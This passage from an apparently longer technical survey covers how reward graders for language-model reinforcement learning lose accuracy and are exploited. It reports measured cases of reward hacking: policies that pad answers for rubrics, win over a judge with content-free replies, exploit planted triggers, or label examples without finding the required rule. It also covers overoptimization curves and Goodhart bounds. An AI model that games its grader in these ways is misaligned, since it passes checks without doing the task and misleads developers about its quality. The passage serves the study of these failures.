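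In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's score, and then stalled or reversed. The training grader's score didn't show this change, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, since responses grew most in the weak-grader runs, where the gap stopped closing.

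In the medical runs with the weak grader, at three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap had a panel score at most 0.13 points (on a scale of 100) below the highest of any checkpoint. The checkpoint chosen by the training grader's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below that maximum. The differences are small because the panel's score declined only slightly after its peak. A developer can't recognise the peak until training has passed it, and must then go back to a saved checkpoint.

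The gap cannot detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how close the policy has come to writing as the rubric requires. In the runs with the strong grader, it kept shrinking until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy. It will also shrink for a policy that learns to pad its answers because the rubric rewards padding.

### Rule-based and model graders in mathematics

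Mathematics has answer keys, so it offers a cleaner test of whether a more accurate grader leads to a better policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first tested three common rule-based graders. More than 99% of the answers these graders accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

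Like Xu and colleagues, they then added a language model to recheck whatever the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The table shows each policy's best score, averaged over six benchmarks for mathematics and taken from a test of graduate-level questions for science.

| Who rechecks the rejected answers | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
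|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Nobody, rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| A small reasoning model | 57.3 | | |
| The same model, fine-tuned for grading | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-Verifier, another specialised grader | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

On the answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning the grader raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the rewards it gave surged while the reference score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The same divergence appeared on the other two datasets, and on science the policy's best score was below that of the untrained model. The table reports best scores, so it does not show the late collapse.

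Lyu and colleagues later compared the same two graders in their runs with planted habits. The fine-tuned grader was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the model it was fine-tuned from in only one. The runs started from the same policies with both graders, so the difference came from which tricks each grader accepted.

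Accuracy tests sample the answers that policies usually give, but exploitation depends on unusual ones. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on a range of graders, and most of the models that write out their reasoning accepted some of them, including models that had caused no trouble in training. Larger models were fooled less often on average, but they were still fooled. Some model graders accept empty or generic text, and policies trained against them have ended up producing little else. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes one such run, in which the grader marked about 90% of the policy's content-free replies as correct.

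Graders that return only a verdict were much harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one such grader, xVerify-3B, as the second check. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout, and the policy's accuracy was at its highest when the run ended. They suggest that a misleading response has more opportunity to steer the verdict when the grader writes out its reasoning. They also think that training a grader only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore superficial features. They compared few graders in training, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

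Policies can also exploit a deterministic program if it checks only part of the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the policy should find a general rule, but the program checks only whether the policy labels the given examples correctly. One trained model listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The program checked the labels correctly every time, but like an incomplete rubric, it didn't check everything the task required.

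## Does a grader stay accurate as the policy changes?

Training changes the responses a grader has to judge, so an unchanged grader that is right 90% of the time at the start may be right much less often later.

A grader can lose accuracy in three ways as the policy changes. The policy may write more of the responses that the grader has always misjudged. Its responses may become unlike those a learned grader was trained on. Or the policy's responses may improve until the remaining mistakes are hard to spot. The falling accuracy curve looks much the same in all three cases.

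### The same grader on a different mix of responses

Suppose a grader accepts every wrong answer that contains a trigger, and 5% of the other wrong answers. If a share $s$ of the wrong answers contains the trigger, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = s + 0.05\,(1-s)$$

The table also gives J, on the assumption that the grader accepts 95% of right answers throughout.

| Wrong answers with the trigger | False positive rate | J |
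|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.71 |
| 60% | 62% | 0.33 |

The grader would give any particular response the same verdict in all three rows. Only the mix of responses has changed, and it can change quickly. With the simple update rule and step size used earlier for a spreading trigger, the share of wrong answers with the trigger grows from 2% to 60% in about 45 steps.

Egashira and colleagues saw this shift when their policies learned to give near misses and the grader's false positive rate rose to nearly 1. With the leaky unit tests, though, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed.

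Precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, can change even when the grader's error rates don't. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 53% when the policy is right 20% of the time, and 95% when it is right 80% of the time. With fixed error rates, precision therefore rises as the policy gets better and falls as it gets worse.

### Two model graders measured during training

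Plesner and colleagues tracked the errors of two graders, each on responses from the policy it was used to train. Instead of running the unit tests, each grader was a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The researchers could still run the tests, so they knew which predictions were wrong. The policy was Qwen3 8B, and the graders were Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The untrained policy scored 0.487 on the held-out problems.

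| Grader | Best held-out score | Step of the best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | about 209 | 0.884 |
| 30B model | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| 4B model | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

Both graders recognised more than 90% of the tests that truly passed. The smaller one had slightly higher recall but lower precision. Its F1 score, which combines the two, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85 over the run. If its recall was 95%, about 23% to 42% of the passes it reported were false.

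With the smaller grader, the policy's true score declined after step 39 while the grader's reward kept rising, which is consistent with the policy learning to get false passes. But Plesner and colleagues warn against using the curves to compare the graders, because each grader scored a different policy's responses. The policy trained with the smaller grader wrote worse programs, which by itself lowers precision. They also ran each set-up only once, and their records do not show which of two rules for badly formatted code each run used. To separate the grader's effect on precision from the policy's, both graders would have to score the same responses.

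### Responses outside a learned grader's range

A *process reward model* scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. One way to build such a model, described in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), compares two language models:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\pi_\phi$ is a copy that developers have tuned on solutions labeled right or wrong. A step that is twice as probable under the tuned copy as under the reference model gets a reward of $\beta \ln 2$, about 0.69$\beta$. The tuning fits these probabilities to labels only for the kinds of solution it included. If the policy later writes other kinds of solution, the ratio still gives a reward, but that reward has not been checked against any labels.

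*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points to a related mismatch that exists before the policy changes. Developers fit the ratio to whole solutions, because the labels apply to final answers, but then use it to score unfinished ones.

According to Gupta and Joshi, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), which introduced the PRIME training method, found that a process reward model trained beforehand and then kept fixed lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. *Is PRM Necessary?* finds a similar weakness without training a policy. On solutions by two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, existing process reward models did worse than taking the most common answer. This may be because the solutions are unfamiliar in style, harder to find errors in, or both.

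The policy can also learn the surface style that a process reward model favors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Reward Under Attack* (2026), one policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained in training when the researchers rephrased its responses. A grader that scored only the reasoning should have given the rephrased responses about the same scores.

### Mistakes that become harder to spot

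In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen language models, each as both a writer and a grader of answers. The graders worked through each problem without an answer key, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues measured the *true negative rate*, the share of wrong answers that a grader rejects, only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once.

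Qwen2.5-72B, used as the grader, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in general knowledge and logical reasoning, and with nearly every grader, including one with 235 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes the writers made. Weak writers often contradict themselves, which a grader detects. Strong writers may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the solution is wrong but internally consistent. A separate model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as the writers got stronger.

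Overall accuracy can hide this decline. In the table below, the true negative rates come from Zhou and colleagues, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 30% | 85% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 68% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The grader's accuracy rises by eight points because the stronger policy gives it more right answers, which are easy to accept, but the grader can now barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its errors are also systematic, since it favors wrong answers that are internally consistent, and training against it may teach the policy to write them.

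Graders also tend to reject more right answers on difficult problems. They often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a right answer when their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the grader's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same work found that graders rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A developer who moves to harder prompts as the policy improves should therefore also expect more false negatives.

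Zhou and colleagues also used graders to filter out wrong answers. On answers from strong writers, filtering with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the figures are dated.

The experiment compared different models, but a policy usually changes less during training than Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. The graders also had no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar decline in graders that have one as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly in reinforcement learning. Graders with a rubric probably fall between those with a reference answer and those without. Checking whether a response says that ice is less dense than water is equally easy for good and poor responses, but a criterion such as "the reasoning contains no errors" gets harder to judge as the errors get subtler.

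### When the policy's own votes are the grader

When the answer key is the policy's own most common answer to each problem, the grader changes as the policy changes.

Most rewards can be correct even when the majority vote is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15. Two of eight responses give 12, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The most common answer is 12, so the two responses that gave it earn an undeserved reward. The other six correctly earn nothing, so the reward is right for 75% of the responses. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

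Training then removes the disagreement that made the rewards accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy for a fixed vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. Every response then gets the wrong reward if the majority answer is wrong, as in the example, where all eight responses end up giving the answer 12, and the right reward if it is correct. If nothing else happened, reward accuracy would therefore move towards the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct.

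In an experiment by He and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the policy at first did as well as one trained on the true answers, or better. Its reward then kept rising while the accuracy of that reward fell, from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps according to Gupta and Joshi.

Reward accuracy fell much further for other policies. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was near zero by step 200, which means that the model's responses agreed on a wrong answer to almost every problem. For a model of the same size that had first learned from worked solutions, it stayed above 0.8 throughout. Some of the original majority answers were right, so accuracy can't fall to zero just because the policy settles on the original majority answer to each problem. Training on one problem must also have damaged the policy's answers to others.

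The effect of training set size is consistent with this reading. The policy stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, and always collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only around those problems, while training on a large set changes it as a whole. After 600 steps, the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point was about half as large with 32 training problems as with 512.

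The collapse came sooner with more votes per problem, even though more votes should make the majority more reliable. It came within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight, the run was still stable after a full pass through the data. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

A policy can grade itself more successfully on tasks where checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The policy wrote an expression and then, in reply to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. The accuracy of these rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled just above 0.5. The share of correct solutions kept rising despite this low accuracy.

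### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A plain accuracy figure counts every response equally, but training concentrates on the responses that score highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much this matters. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained policy and $r$ the proxy reward. They assume that the untrained policy's gold rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy gives out the same set of scores but may assign them in the wrong order. The average gold reward after training is then

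$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the gold reward of a response with proxy reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to such responses. The weight rises with the proxy reward, and the effect grows as $\beta$ shrinks and the policy moves further from its start. At a $\beta$ of 1, the top tenth of the proxy scale supplies 15% of the policy's responses. At 0.1, it supplies 63%.

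Take two graders that each make one mistake. One ranks the better half of the responses in reverse order, and the other does the same to the worse half. On the untrained policy's responses they are equally accurate, because each puts a random pair in the wrong order 25% of the time. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, both move the policy equally far in KL divergence, but the formula gives very different results:

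| Grader | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| (untrained policy) | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 0.90 |
| Reverses the worse half | 0.90 |
| Reverses the better half | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues find that a grader which ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

Their model has no triggers, because two responses of equal quality always get the same proxy reward. But the weight in the formula depends on the proxy reward, so a poor answer that got the top score because of a trigger would gain as much probability as a good answer with that score. A developer with time to check 100 grades therefore learns more by checking the responses with the highest scores than by checking a random sample.

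### Does refreshing the grader restore its accuracy?

As the policy changes, developers can update the grader on the policy's current outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard way to do this for reward models that learn from human preferences, in which developers periodically collect new human judgments during training and use them to update the reward model. They call this costly and slow.

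PRIME makes it easy to update the grader where a program can check final answers. In each round, the policy writes solutions and the program marks them right or wrong. The process reward model learns from these marks before its scores help to update the policy, so its training data never lag far behind the policy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* presents these updates as a remedy for reward hacking, and Gupta and Joshi report the loss of accuracy only for the version without the updates. The method depends on the program's marks, so it does not help with open-ended tasks that have no such program.

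Updating a grader without outside information seems only to delay its failure. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested rewarding a policy for confidence in its own words. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy exploited a frozen copy of the grader near step 100, while a copy that changed with the policy resisted exploitation for 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, the changing version also collapsed.

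Zhang and colleagues prepared rubrics in advance for better responses than the policy could yet write, rather than updating them as the policy changed. For each prompt, they scored a pool of answers from stronger models with the current rubric and picked the top two. GPT-4.1 then looked for what distinguished the two answers and used it to add or sharpen criteria, and the cycle repeated. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The table gives the medical results, with win rates against Qwen3-8B.

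| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rate also rose in finance, from 37.2% to 49.6%, and on general prompts, from 31.3% to 39.7%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. However, physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and those scores rose too. These results measure the policies rather than the grader's accuracy. A policy can improve because the rubric has better criteria, even if the grader judges each criterion no more accurately than before.

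Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) that fine-tuned a grader on short strings known to fool it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. A new search then found other strings that fooled the updated grader 8.75% to 31% of the time. The update restored accuracy on the policy's responses, but the grader was still vulnerable to such strings.

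### What an accuracy figure from before training can predict

An early accuracy measurement can separate very good graders from poor ones. Gupta and Joshi report from *VerifyBench* (2026) that graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy predict little about how well the policy will train. xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based program at classifying answers, but as a training reward it added only 0.8 points. A grader that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) recommends evaluating process reward models by their effect on the policy.

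An early check can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a developer checks the grader on 1,000 responses, half of them wrong. If 2% of the wrong answers contain the trigger, the sample includes about ten, and a careful reader may notice what they have in common. If only one in 10,000 wrong answers contains it, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes none.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training. It also helps to keep responses from several checkpoints and sort them by kind, for example by format, length or whether they contain a suspicious phrase. If the error rate within each kind stays the same while the overall rate rises, the policy is producing more of the kinds the grader often misjudges, and correcting the grader on those kinds should fix the problem. If the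 rate rises within each kind, the responses have probably moved outside the grader's range or become harder to judge, and the developer needs new labels or a stronger grader.

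## How does true quality change as the grader's score keeps rising?

During training against a flawed grader, proxy reward and gold reward often rise together at first, then gold reward levels off and falls while proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this last stage *overoptimization*. Mahmoud and colleagues saw it on HealthBench in the medical policy they trained with the weak grader.

### The first measured curves

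The standard description of these curves comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). At the time, developers mostly used *reward models* as graders. A reward model is a language model that returns one number for a response, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward instead.

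This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

They optimized the proxy reward in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO, updates the policy to increase that reward.

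To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting policy, in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. They plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, $d$, which behaves like a distance between policies. Two formulas fitted the results:

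$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains diminish. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

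$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper's appendix gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

This example uses $\alpha = 1$ for both methods, with $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n sampling and $\beta = 0.5$ for reinforcement learning. These are illustrative round numbers, not fitted values.

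| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | **1.00** | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | **1.36** |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 55 | | 0 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt, and the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. Under the other formula, the decline is slower, and the gain reaches zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

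Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory implied them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then successfully predicted the gold reward up to $n$ = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

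### What moves the peak

A larger proxy model has a smaller $\beta$. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the improvement from a larger proxy came from $\beta$. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it matter. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

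More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave almost the same test loss as training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clearly lower loss.

The policy's size had little effect on when gold reward peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The researchers had thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. They tried only these two sizes, but Mahmoud and colleagues' larger medical policies showed a similar pattern.

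Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also estimated what developers could gain by replacing the grader during training. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh grader. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains $\frac{d}{k}(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k})$, and the total is

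$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With the example's coefficients, one replacement halfway to $d = 4$ would raise the gain from 1.23 to 2.61. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and the researchers expect the calculation to fail when the stages become very short.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which adjust the policy on pairs of responses without training a separate reward model. Gold reward, measured by GPT-4's judgments of summaries, still rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

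*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the comparison of grader sizes with language models as graders. Policies wrote pairs of stories, a grader with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better story in each pair, and a version of DPO trained the policies on those choices. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold judgments. Increasing the grader's size generally helped, even when the grader was already larger than the policy.

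At every grader size, graders that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test set than graders that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the reasoning graders reached a lower peak gold rating. One such policy peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same grader before its fine-tuning was at 542 at that step. The reasoning graders were also trained by a different method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

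### Noise alone does not cause a downturn

Random errors don't cancel out when selection keeps only the highest-scoring response. They inflate the proxy reward, but they don't by themselves make the gold reward fall.

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that among responses with a proxy reward of $c$, the average gold reward is

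$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction on the right is the slope of a regression of gold reward on proxy reward. If gold reward has variance 1 and the grader's error has variance 0.25, the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so each extra point of proxy reward adds 0.8 points of gold reward on average, however far selection goes. The best of 100 responses by proxy reward would have an average proxy reward of 2.80 and an average gold reward of 2.24. With a perfect grader, the average gold reward would be 2.51.

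When the grader's errors are normally distributed, the slope of true quality against the score is never negative, so true quality can fall only with a different kind of error. The result also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded.

Gao and colleagues connect this to *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to selection for noise and most of $\beta$ to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy gives higher scores for length even after more length stops helping. This is their interpretation of the coefficients, which they did not test directly.

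An error that is the same for every response doesn't cause a downturn either, because it doesn't change how the responses rank, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The paper also summarizes earlier theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues, in which gold reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

### Rare, large errors

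If a few of the grader's errors are very large, true quality can start to fall as the score keeps rising, even when the errors are independent of quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly and adds 10 points to the remaining one, whatever its quality. Selection keeps only the responses that score above a threshold, and keeping a share $s$ of all responses corresponds to a KL divergence of $-\ln s$.

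| Threshold | Share of responses kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.8 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 6.1 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 6.9 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.002% | 10.7 | 2.37 |

At a threshold of 4, responses with the mistaken bonus make up 97% of those that remain, and their quality is only average. Quality recovers at a threshold of 12 because every remaining response has the bonus, so only the good ones among them pass.

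A distribution has a *heavy tail* if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the grader's errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the errors have light tails, satisfy a further technical condition and are independent of an unbounded true quality, this average eventually rises without limit, though the table shows that it can dip on the way.

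They also prove that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$. An error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion responses. A policy that produced such a response once in 1,000 would raise its average proxy reward by about 15, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only 0.02 nats. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

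The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not look heavy-tailed. Scores for responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, and a search for strings with unusually high rewards found little. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they tested only two open reward models, both small by current standards, and could not search every possible string.

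### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors have light tails, something else must have caused the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true quality. In their example, quality again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exactly right about responses with a quality below −1 or above 1. For responses in between, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2.

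The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with lucky errors, because an excellent response never scores above its true quality. Average quality ends up no higher than about 1 however strict the selection becomes, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only for bias would find none.

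Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that when quality and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the mediocre responses. Either their conditions exclude such cases, or they measure the effect differently. They also give an example in which overoptimization occurs with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal.

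*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains three possible outcomes by comparing the tails of quality and grader error. If quality has the heavier tail, further optimization remains useful (*benign*). As the error's tail grows heavier relative to quality's, further optimization first becomes useless (*weak*) and then harmful (*strong*). The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so this ordering is only a guide for other distributions.

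A rubric reward lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a policy cannot earn unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence when the reward is bounded. A downturn under a rubric must therefore come from errors that depend on the response, such as the exploitable errors in the experiments with planted biases. These errors can still do harm when the reward is bounded, as the collapse in the "python" runs showed.

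### How high can the peak go?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the grader and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use. The largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

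In this model, the gold rewards of all possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n sampling illustrates the formula, since the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average and selecting it uses about $\ln n$ nats of KL divergence.

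The data impose the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only about $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. Together the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a grader that come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound suggests letting a policy move only until $K$ reaches about $\ln(pM)$, because optimizing beyond that point brings no further gain.

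If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), the ceiling with 1,000 comparisons is 3.9 standard deviations, and a policy needs 7.6 nats to reach it. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is 38% higher, at 5.4 standard deviations, and a policy needs 14.5 nats to reach it.

The law sets a ceiling on gold reward but does not predict a decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the proxy reward also raises the gold reward on average. This is not guaranteed with real graders, and gold reward may fall once a policy moves past the useful distance.

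In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. To measure the height of the peak for each proxy, the researchers increased the amount of optimization and recorded the highest gold reward. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this height between proxies, far more than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did.

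They then made the labels noisy by choosing the preferred response at random, with odds that depended on the difference in gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The fit dropped only to about 95% or 96%, and the theory predicts the same form for noisy labels, with a lower constant. This label noise is random error in the grader's training data, not in its verdicts, and it does not prevent the grader from improving with more data.

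The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as its square root, and the two are hard to tell apart over this range. Each fit uses ten models. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results do not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by *tilting*, which reweights a fixed pool of responses in favor of high proxy rewards. Neither method trains a policy, so neither can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write. They leave tests with policy training to future work. Those tests matter because reinforcement learning can make a very rare trigger common.

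### Runs in which quality never rises

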